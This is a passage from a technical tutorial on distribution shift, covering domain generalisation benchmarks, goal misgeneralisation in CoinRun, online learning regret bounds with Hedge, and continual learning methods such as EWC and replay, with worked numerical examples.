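Choosing among the 20 resulting models is also a problem when there is no data from the target, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing is incomplete. They tried three rules. The first selects the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and selects the settings that do best on the one left out. The third uses labelled data from the test environment, which a real developer would not have. The table gives average accuracy over the seven data sets.

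| Method | Chosen on held-out training data | Chosen by leaving out environments | Chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL (matches the means and covariances of features) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, none of the eight specialised methods beat the average of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than 0.9 points under any model-selection rule. ERM also beat the best published averages on all four data sets where they compared them, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on a set of household objects. They suspect that most of this improvement came from a larger network, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning, and they allow that some competitors might benefit from the same techniques.

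On Colored MNIST, the rule for selecting a model mattered more than the training method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models using held-out training data, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over the three possible test environments. When they selected models using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Models that use colour do better on held-out training data, so even if one of the 20 IRM models ignores colour, selecting on those data will tend to reject it.

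Later tests have covered more algorithms and benchmarks, but no method has been clearly best. The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covers fourteen algorithms. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that neither IRM nor a version of CORAL improved on ERM for any data set in another large benchmark.

Scores on DomainBed have since risen a lot, mostly because of web-scale pretraining, which makes it harder to tell whether the methods themselves have improved. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that every method they tested did poorly on images the pretrained model had not already learned to match with their labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes new leaderboards for models trained from scratch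 or pretrained without labels, with several test environments instead of one.

ERM's strong results may also depend on the kind of shift in these data sets. *OoD-Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, where new environments contain new kinds of input, from correlation shift, where a feature's relation to the label changes. IRM was designed for problems like Colored MNIST, which has a correlation shift. In DomainBed's other six data sets, according to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the environment changes the images but probably not how they map to labels.

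### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found another result that seemed to favour ERM. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy). On many data sets the points lay close to a rising straight line. Changing the model size, amount of training data or training duration moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

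The line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is straight only after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If the line lies half a unit below the diagonal, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has 78% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% has 87%. The more accurate model loses 8 points rather than 12, a pattern Recht and colleagues had already noticed with ImageNet-V2.

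The line explained 99.6% of the variance between models on ImageNet-V2 (R² = 0.996) and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. For animals at new camera traps, R² was 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. The tumour slides in WILDS were a clear exception, since models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital.

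Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found cases where OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, on the tumour slides and on four of five other data sets. They disputed what some researchers had concluded from the line. If it always held, developers could improve OOD accuracy simply by improving in-distribution accuracy. Some researchers also inferred that harmful spurious correlations must be rare, since a model that exploited one would have high in-distribution accuracy and low OOD accuracy.

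### The dispute over benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line is a sign of an unsuitable test. They say most benchmarks lack the shifts in spurious correlations that domain generalisation methods are designed to handle.

For example, one model might use shape and be right 75% of the time everywhere, while another uses colour and is right 90% of the time in training. If colour still matches the label in 80% of test cases, the colour model drops ten points but remains more accurate than the shape model. The benchmark then ranks the shortcut higher, and the model with higher in-distribution accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy. The ranking reverses only if the match falls below 75%. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal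 Representation Learning*, states a similar condition, that the spurious correlation must be reversed or become much less informative outside the training distribution.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that a benchmark meeting their conditions does not show accuracy on the line, but they find that most leading benchmarks still do. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model for detecting collapsed lungs to illustrate what such benchmarks can miss. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube may do well on most hospitals' archived X-rays but miss the patients who have not yet been treated.

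However, the absence of a rising line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that a benchmark is good. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative.

Another paper from 2025 looked for hidden reversals inside existing benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of S examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse:

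$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\,a_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here s_j indicates whether example j is in the subset, a_ID lists the models' in-distribution accuracies, and a_OOD(s) lists their accuracies on the subset, both after the probit transformation. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

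| OOD data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photos from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals at another camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
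| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. This is possible because a large improvement on a few examples can outweigh a slight decline on many. If model B is two points worse than model A on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the rest, it is about three points better overall.

A search through thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. For the X-rays, it stayed negative even when those models came from different network families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not simply the hardest ones. The share of X-rays labelled "no finding" was nearly the same in the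 subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), which suggests that the better models had not just become biased towards one label.

The checks are less informative about why the relation reverses. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain pleural conditions, compared with 61% overall, but most of the data sets have no such records. Automatically generated descriptions of the selected images, such as "motion blur" or "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent. Some subsets may reflect shortcuts that people could recognise, while others may be collections of images that have little in common and would never occur together in practice.

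Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also discuss a case for the opposite view, that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the OOD data as a whole. They reply that this ignores the people in the subset. If a correlation between gender and occupation persists everywhere, a recommendation system that relies on it will score well in every test and still give worse results to people who do not fit the pattern. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A hospital whose patients resemble the whole OOD set can reasonably prefer the model with the higher in-distribution accuracy, but it would need separate results for patient groups to know whom that choice harms.

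### Goal misgeneralisation

Spurious correlations also affect reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent in a new environment but uses its skills to reach a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021). In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Di Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent often still avoided the obstacles, but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

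"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which one was intended. More levels of the same kind would not have helped because, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the training environments had to differ in the relevant respect. The failure became rarer as Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels.

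*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that a little variation in training can be enough. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level at test time. Choosing this variation was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an attempt to correct the goal an agent learned when the coin was always at the end of the level. The agent, called ACE, continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and generalised to the coin. Like methods that adapt to unlabelled inputs, this requires access to the new environment, which strict domain generalisation does not allow.

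### No informative invariant feature in the alternating-label problem

In the alternating-label problem, treat each block of 20 steps as an environment. Suppose that when a feature of x takes a given value, the label is +1 with probability p in task 1. Task 2 reverses all labels, so the probability there is 1 − p. If the feature is invariant, these two probabilities must be equal, so p = 1/2. This holds for every value of every invariant feature, so none of them helps predict the label, and an invariant predictor's error stays at 50%.

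Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses no features is always invariant, and IRM can do no better than that here. Group DRO cannot either, because a fixed predictor's error rates in the two tasks add up to 100%, so the larger one is at least 50%.

The order of the blocks would help, but neither method uses it. IRM adds up terms for each environment and group DRO takes a maximum over environments, so order doesn't affect either result. Suppose one history is tasks 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and another is tasks 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Both contain three blocks of each task, so each method must produce the same predictor for both histories. Yet task 1 seems likely to come next in the first history, while task 2 seems likely to continue in the second.

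Arjovsky and colleagues criticise shuffling examples because it destroys information about how the data change between environments. Treating the environments as an unordered set likewise destroys information about how they change over time. This usually loses nothing when the environments are hospitals, which have no natural order, but when they are ordered by date, it discards the evidence a learner would need to predict the next one.

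## Online learning: updating after every observation

An online learner takes data in the order they arrive and never stops training. In each round it predicts a label, sees the correct one, incurs a loss for any mistake and updates its predictor before the next round. Each example first tests the learner and then trains it, so there is no separate test set. The learner that reversed its rule after two contradictions in the alternating-label problem was a simple online learner.

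### Regret in place of risk

Online learning theory does not assume that the data come from any distribution, so it cannot judge a learner by its risk. Instead, theorists compare the learner with another predictor on the same data. The difference in total loss is the regret:

$$R_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u)$$

Here ℓ_t is the loss in round t, θ_t the learner's parameters in that round, and u the comparison predictor's parameters. Static regret uses the same u in every round, usually the best fixed choice in hindsight. If static regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss is in the long run no worse than that of the best fixed predictor.

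*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed guess in hindsight. If it always guesses the average of the earlier numbers, its regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 over 10,000 rounds. This bound holds even if the adversary sees each guess before picking, and it does not require future numbers to resemble past ones. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers so far, and the t-th number can move that average by at most about 1/t, so the previous average is almost as good a guess as the new one.

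With other losses, always using the predictor with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose two options alternate in being right, and a small difference in the first round means that the current leader is always wrong in the next round. In Orabona's version of this example, the learner loses about 1 per round, while a fixed compromise between the options loses nothing. The learner can avoid this by changing its parameters gradually.

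### Online gradient descent

After each round, online gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss just paid:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\theta_t-\eta\,g_t\big)$$

Here g_t is the gradient of ℓ_t at θ_t, and η is the step size. If the step leaves the permitted region of parameters, Π moves the result to the nearest point inside it. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) attributes the method to Zinkevich.

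The proof needs three conditions. The permitted region is convex (it has no holes or dents) and has diameter D, the gradient's length never exceeds G, and each loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that it never lies below its tangents. Take any fixed u in the region. Moving to the nearest permitted point cannot increase the distance to u, so

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|\theta_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

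By convexity, g_t · (θ_t − u) is at least ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(u), the regret in round t. Rearranging gives

$$\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u)\le\frac{\|\theta_t-u\|^2-\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2$$

When one adds up all T rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. The total is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the step size η = D/(G√T) makes this as small as possible:

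$$R_T(u)\le DG\sqrt{T}$$

When the learner does much worse than u in a round, its update moves it closer to u, and this cannot continue indefinitely. Average regret is at most DG/√T, which approaches zero as T grows. If T is unknown in advance, steps of D/(G√t) achieve a bound only 1.5 times as large, according to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*. Orabona shows that no method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

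The derivation uses no probability, so this bound, unlike the finite-class bound, holds for every sequence. Little is lost if the data are iid, because the average of the learner's parameters over all rounds then has an expected risk within DG/√T of the best. Convexity is the condition that fails most often in practice. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so the guarantee does not cover networks updated this way.

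### No regret and 50% error

For the alternating-label problem, let θ be between −1 and 1. The learner predicts sign(x) with probability (1 + θ)/2 and the opposite label otherwise. Its expected error is (1 − θ)/2 in task 1 and (1 + θ)/2 in task 2. Then D = 2 and G = 1/2, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100.

Every fixed θ has an average error of 50% over the two tasks, so the guarantee only limits the learner's average error to 51%. The recommended step size is 0.04, which moves θ by 0.02 per round. Starting from 0, θ rises to 0.4 during each block of task 1 and falls back to 0 during each block of task 2. The learner's average error is 50.5%, slightly worse than coin-flipping, and its regret is 50, well within the bound. A larger step size would reduce the error a lot here, but the static guarantee gives no reason to choose one.

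### Comparison predictors that change

Dynamic regret replaces the fixed u with a sequence u₁, …, u_T, which may change in every round. Competing with a sequence that changes arbitrarily is hopeless, so the bounds depend on how far the sequence moves in total, its path length:

$$P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$$

Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, proved that the best achievable dynamic regret is of order √(T(1 + P_T)). For any learner and any path length up to TD, some sequence forces regret of this order. Online gradient descent can match this bound if its step size suits the path length, but the learner doesn't know the path length in advance. Their method, Ader, runs several copies of online gradient descent, each with double the step size of the one before, and gives more weight to the copies with lower losses. Eight copies are enough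 for 10,000 rounds.

With ten switches between the two tasks in 10,000 rounds, the path length is 20, since each switch moves the ideal θ between 1 and −1. Orabona's bound for gradient descent with the best step size is then about 458 mistakes, or 4.6% of rounds. With ten switches in a million rounds, the bound is under 0.5%.

In the alternating-label problem, however, switches keep coming every 20 steps, so P_T is about T/10 and

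$$\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}\approx\sqrt{T^2/10}\approx 0.32\,T$$

The bound now grows in proportion to T, so the average regret it allows never shrinks. For 10,000 rounds, the step size that minimizes the bound is about 1.26, roughly 30 times the static choice, and the bound limits the error to 32%. The actual error with this step size is about 10.5%, because θ needs four rounds to move from one end to the other after each switch. Better tuning can reduce the error to 5%, the same rate achieved by reversing the rule after one contradiction.

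Adaptive regret keeps the comparison predictor fixed but measures regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds and takes the largest value. Good results over a year therefore cannot offset a bad month. One way to keep adaptive regret low is to start a new copy of the learner in every round and weight the copies by their recent performance, so that some copy always started when the current conditions did. A scheme in Orabona's book uses fewer copies, with only 14 active at round 10,000.

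An algorithm that doesn't know when the conditions began makes extra mistakes, which matter more over short stretches. One of Orabona's bounds limits these to about 330 for a stretch of 2,000 rounds that begins at round 10,000, or 16% of the stretch. For a stretch of 20 rounds, the limit is about 31 mistakes, more than there are rounds, so the bound is useless for blocks as short as those in the alternating-label problem.

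### How much past data to keep

With a small step size, old examples influence the model for longer. Many practical systems control this influence more explicitly, by retraining on a window of the latest n examples. A short window leaves too few examples to fit the model well, while a long one includes examples that are out of date.

A rough formula shows the trade-off under slow, steady drift. For a model with d adjustable parameters, the error due to limited data is about √(d/n). If the true rule moves by Δ per step, measured in the same units as the error, then the oldest data in the window are out of date by nΔ. Ignoring constant factors, the total excess error is

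$$E(n)=\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+n\Delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n^*=\left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 examples. The error is then about 0.19, of which 0.126 comes from limited data and 0.063 from drift. With a window of 100 examples the error would be 0.33, and with 5,000 it would be 0.54. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 2,900 examples and the error would fall only to 0.09, about half its earlier value.

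The formula does not apply to sudden or recurring changes, where more data can make predictions worse than guessing if the learner ignores the order of the data. Suppose a learner in the alternating-label problem decides which task is current by a majority vote over its last n labels. With n = 3, it errs on two steps per block, or 10%, and with n = 19 it errs on half the steps. With n = 39, it errs on every step from the second block onwards. From the third block on, the window always contains the 20 labels of the previous block and only 19 that fit the current task.

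### Detecting change and deciding when to update

A drift detector adjusts the window's length to the data. ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent observations, such as whether each prediction was right, and compares its older and newer parts. The window grows until the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, and then ADWIN reports a change and drops older data.

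Small changes take a long time to detect. Suppose a model's old error rate is well established, and its owner accepts one false alarm per 10,000 tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, the detector needs about 460 new labels before a rise of 10 percentage points counts as a change. A rise of 50 points needs only 19, but that is almost a whole block in the alternating-label problem. A more sensitive detector would react sooner but would also raise more false alarms, each of which discards good data.

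Each update also uses resources such as computing time, energy or money. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) studies models with a fixed budget for updates. The best schedule within a budget would depend on future data, so the paper's policy weighs an estimate of each update's benefit, based on past losses, against a running debt. The debt grows with each update and shrinks by the budget allowance every round. If an update uses 1 unit of the budget and the allowance is 0.1 per round, the required benefit starts at 0.4, rises to 1.3 after an update and returns to 0.4 over the next nine rounds if there are no more updates.

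Piaseczny and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than four other policies under simulated drift on four data sets. They intend it for drift that does not repeat. When old conditions return, storing an earlier model can take fewer resources than relearning it.

If each label arrives τ steps late, the best regret guarantee any update can achieve is of order √(τT), so the bound is about five times larger for a delay of 24 steps than for a delay of one step. Such delays are normal in forecasting, because a forecast for 24 hours ahead cannot be checked until the next day.

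*Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested online updates on 13 data sets, including traffic, electricity use and weather. For one recent forecasting model, gradient descent on a correction to the model's internal features cut the squared error by 0.2% to 3.9%. Their own method, a small network that calculates the correction from the current features and past gradients, cut it by 1% to 13% on average over three models. The gains are probably modest partly because the models already receive the latest 96 measurements as input, so they can follow some changes without an update. Earlier studies often trained on the first 25% of the data and tested on the last 70%. Huang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the test period sometimes covers almost two years, and the owner would probably have retrained the model in that time anyway.

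### Hedge over 200 schedules

All the learners described so far react to a change after it happens. De Silva and colleagues report that existing online methods failed on problems where the best predictor changes predictably. But the protocol also allows a learner to anticipate changes, by comparing predictors that depend on the date as well as on x and finding out which of them is right.

The standard tool is Hedge, an algorithm that combines the advice of N experts. An expert is any rule that makes a prediction in each round, whether a person, a formula or another learning algorithm. Hedge follows expert i with probability

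$$p_{t,i}=\frac{e^{-\eta M_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\eta M_{t,j}}}$$

where M_{t,i} is the number of mistakes that expert i has made before round t. The choice has to be random. If the learner's choice between two experts were predictable, an adversary could make the chosen one wrong and the other right in every round. The learner would then make T mistakes, while the better expert would make at most T/2.

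For the alternating-label problem, let each expert be a schedule. It assumes that the tasks take turns in blocks of some length from 1 to 100 steps, and that either task 1 or task 2 comes first. This makes 200 experts, one of which has the correct schedule. The expected regret of Hedge is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{2T\ln N}$$

The factor of one half comes from counting a mistake as +½ and a correct answer as −½, which affects neither the probabilities nor the regret. For T = 10,000 and N = 200, the bound is about 163. The correct schedule makes no mistakes, so Hedge makes at most about 163 on average, or 1.6% of its predictions. A learner that reverses its rule after one contradiction makes 499 mistakes, one for each switch.

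The step size for this bound is 0.065, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. After 200 rounds, an expert that is wrong half the time has made 100 mistakes and has less than 0.2% of its original weight. Once the correct schedule has most of the weight, Hedge switches its predictions at the start of each block, like the learner with the schedule built in.

Adding experts raises the bound only slightly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 200 schedules to a million would raise it from 163 to 263. If one expert were certain to be perfect, the learner could use a simpler method and follow the majority of the experts that had never been wrong. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of them, so a learner starting with 200 would make at most seven mistakes. Hedge does not need a perfect expert, so it also works when labels are noisy or no schedule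 is exactly right.

### Predicting the next gradient

Optimistic methods add a forecast to gradient descent. Rakhlin and Sridharan developed them in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (2012) and *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013). Before each round, the learner receives or calculates a guess $\tilde g_{t+1}$ of the next gradient and acts as if it had already seen it. Without limits on the parameters, the update amounts to

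$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_1-\eta\Big(\tilde g_{t+1}+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i\Big)$$

The static regret is then at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t-\tilde g_t\|^2$$

Only the errors in the guesses now add up over time. With perfect guesses the sum is zero, and the regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs. If the guesses are useless but no longer than G, each error is at most 2G, so with a suitable step size, using them at most doubles the ordinary bound.

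The benefit depends on how the learner guesses the next gradient. In the alternating-label problem, a natural guess is the previous gradient. This is right on 19 of every 20 steps but wrong at each switch, so the learner still reacts too late. If it guesses the gradient from 40 steps earlier, the guess is right at every step after the first two blocks. With a large enough step size, the learner then makes no more mistakes.

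Zhang and colleagues extend Ader to use a supplied model of how the best parameters move. The path length in the dynamic regret bound then measures only departures from that model. In the alternating-label problem, a model that reverses θ every 20 steps predicts every switch, which reduces the path length from about T/10 to zero.

### The choice of comparison class

In these examples, someone had to supply the schedules, the lag of 40 steps or the model of how θ moves, and the guarantees are relative to that choice. If the true blocks last 150 steps instead of 20, none of the 200 schedules fits, and the best of them, with blocks of 50 steps, is wrong about a third of the time. Hedge can match that schedule's error rate and still do far worse than a learner that reverses its prediction after each mistake, which would err on fewer than 1% of steps.

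Including that reactive learner as expert number 201 is a good safeguard. Hedge's error would then be at most about 2.3% with blocks of 150 steps, and its bound for blocks of 20 steps would hardly change. This is a strong reason to combine forecasts with ordinary online learning.

But the learner cannot avoid choosing which experts to include by including one for every sequence of the two tasks. Over T rounds there are 2^T such sequences. Some expert is then sure to be perfect, but ln N is about 0.69T and the regret bound becomes 0.59T, which is worse than guessing. To learn a schedule from past data, the learner needs a class that leaves out most sequences, and the guarantee is useful only if the class still contains one close to what happens.

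## Continual learning: training on new data without losing old skills

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks so that it gains new skills and keeps earlier ones. For example, a hospital's model that learns to read images from a new scanner must still read images from the old one. An online learner is scored only on its next prediction, so its regret doesn't measure whether it could still handle last year's data. The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data.

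### How new training overwrites old skills

Gradient descent on a new task changes every weight that affects the new loss, including weights that the model uses for an old task. For example, a model might have two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is always (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. Training sets w₁ to 1, and w₂ stays at its starting value of 0 because x₂ is always 0.

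In task B the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 3. The model's output is 1, which is 2 too low. Both weights have the same gradient, so both rise by 1, from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Task B is now correct, but the output for task A has risen from 1 to 2. The weights (1, 2) would have been correct for both tasks, but task B's loss is the same at (1, 2) and (2, 1), so training on task B alone does not favor (1, 2).

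*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) showed the same effect with handwritten digits. Each task used its own fixed, random shuffle of the pixels, applied to every image. When a network was trained on a second task in the ordinary way, its accuracy on the first fell and kept falling as training continued.

### Three settings and three measures

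How hard it is to keep old skills depends on what information the model is given at test time. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings, which they illustrate with Split MNIST, where a network learns the ten digits one pair at a time. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which pair an image comes from and chooses between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even. In class-incremental learning, it has to classify the image as one of the ten digits.

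The class-incremental setting requires the model to separate classes that never appeared together in training. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives the example of a model that first learns to tell 1 from 2 and then 7 from 8. At test time it must also tell 1 from 7.

Let $A_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task j after training on task i. After m tasks, the usual measures are

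$$\text{average accuracy}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}A_{m,j}$$

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j<m}(A_{j,j}-A_{m,j})$$

$$\text{forward transfer}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i<m}(A_{i,i+1}-A_{i+1})$$

Here $A_j$ is the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on task j. (Adel also describes this reference as a network trained on task j alone, which is a much higher standard.) Many papers report backward transfer, which is forgetting with the sign reversed. Suppose a network learns three two-class tasks with these accuracies:

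| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| Task 2 | 80% | 94% | 64% |
| Task 3 | 70% | 85% | 93% |

The network's average accuracy is 82.7%. It has lost 25 points on task 1 and 9 on task 2, so its average forgetting is 17 points. An untrained network would score 50%. This network beat that by 10 and 14 points on two tasks before training on them, so its average forward transfer is 12 points.

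### Replay

Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them into the training data for each new task. In the two-weight example, a single stored example from task A is enough, because only the weights (1, 2) then give zero loss. But the developer has to keep old data, which privacy rules may forbid in a hospital.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old examples once training on a task is over. It adds a penalty to the loss of the new task, $L_B$:

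$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

Here $\theta^*_i$ is the value of parameter i after the old task, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value, and $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i=E_x\,E_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

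The inputs x come from the old task, and the labels y come from the network's own predicted probabilities. $F_i$ is large if a small change in parameter i would change those probabilities a lot.

In the two-weight example, with output noise of variance 1, $F_i$ is the average of $x_i^2$ in task A. This is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so w₂ can move freely. Training on task B ends at (1, 2) for any positive λ, which is correct for both tasks. If both springs had stiffness 1, with λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, training would end at about (1.67, 0.67). The output would be 0.67 too high for task A and 0.67 too low for task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar failure on the shuffled digits, where equal springs constrained the network too much to learn the second task.

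They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, in a random order that returned to the same games several times. They capped each game's score at 1, where 1 meant human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while the agent with EWC learned several games. That agent also relied on other mechanisms, including a few parameters specific to each game and a module that inferred which game it was playing.

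EWC treats each weight separately, which is a crude approximation. In task B only the sum of the two weights matters, so raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 would do no harm, but EWC would penalise both changes. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found that many implementations, including popular software libraries, add a further error by summing the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. Gradients of +1 and −1 from two examples then cancel out, although both examples depend on the weight. On a task-incremental test with small photos, average accuracy was 69.5% without protection, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 84.9% with the exact calculation.

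### Separate modules

A third approach gives each task its own parameters. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes *Progressive Networks*, which add a new column of layers for each task and connect it to the earlier columns so that it can reuse their features. The old columns don't change, so the network forgets nothing, but it grows with every task. A developer can instead freeze a large pretrained model and train a small adapter for each task, such as LoRA's low-rank corrections.

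The system must then select the right module for each input. In *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between task-specific parameters, which don't interfere with each other but require the system to infer the task, and shared parameters, which avoid that step but can allow forgetting. One method they tested, L2P, keeps a pool of trained prompts (extra inputs to the network's layers) and retrieves those whose keys best match the image. Most methods did much worse when each task's training images came from a single domain, such as sketches, and the test covered all domains. A simpler method that updated the whole network at a low learning rate beat all those based on prompts and adapters.

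### How simple replay compares

Van de Ven and colleagues tested the main approaches on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photos into ten tasks. The table gives average accuracy after the last task. The replay methods stored 100 images per class.

| Method | Digits, task | Digits, domain | Digits, class | Photos, task | Photos, domain | Photos, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
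| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Simple replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| A-GEM | 98.5% | 87.7% | 65.1% | 73.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| Separate networks | 99.6% | – | – | 76.8% | – | – |
| Training on all data together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

In the class-incremental digit test, an unprotected network scores about 20% because it recognises only the last two of the ten digits. EWC barely improves on this because it protects the old distinction between 1 and 2, but its training never compares a 1 with a 7. Simple replay reached 88.8% with under 2% of the old images. On photos, it stored a fifth of the training data and still scored 12 points below joint training.

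A-GEM uses the same stored images as simple replay, but changes a training step only if it would raise the loss on them. It did worse than simple replay in every column. Some methods with an additional generative model did better than simple replay in the class-incremental tests. In the task-incremental setting, separate small networks, which share nothing between tasks, beat both EWC and replay, so success in that setting is weak evidence that a method can share knowledge between tasks.

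### Loss of plasticity

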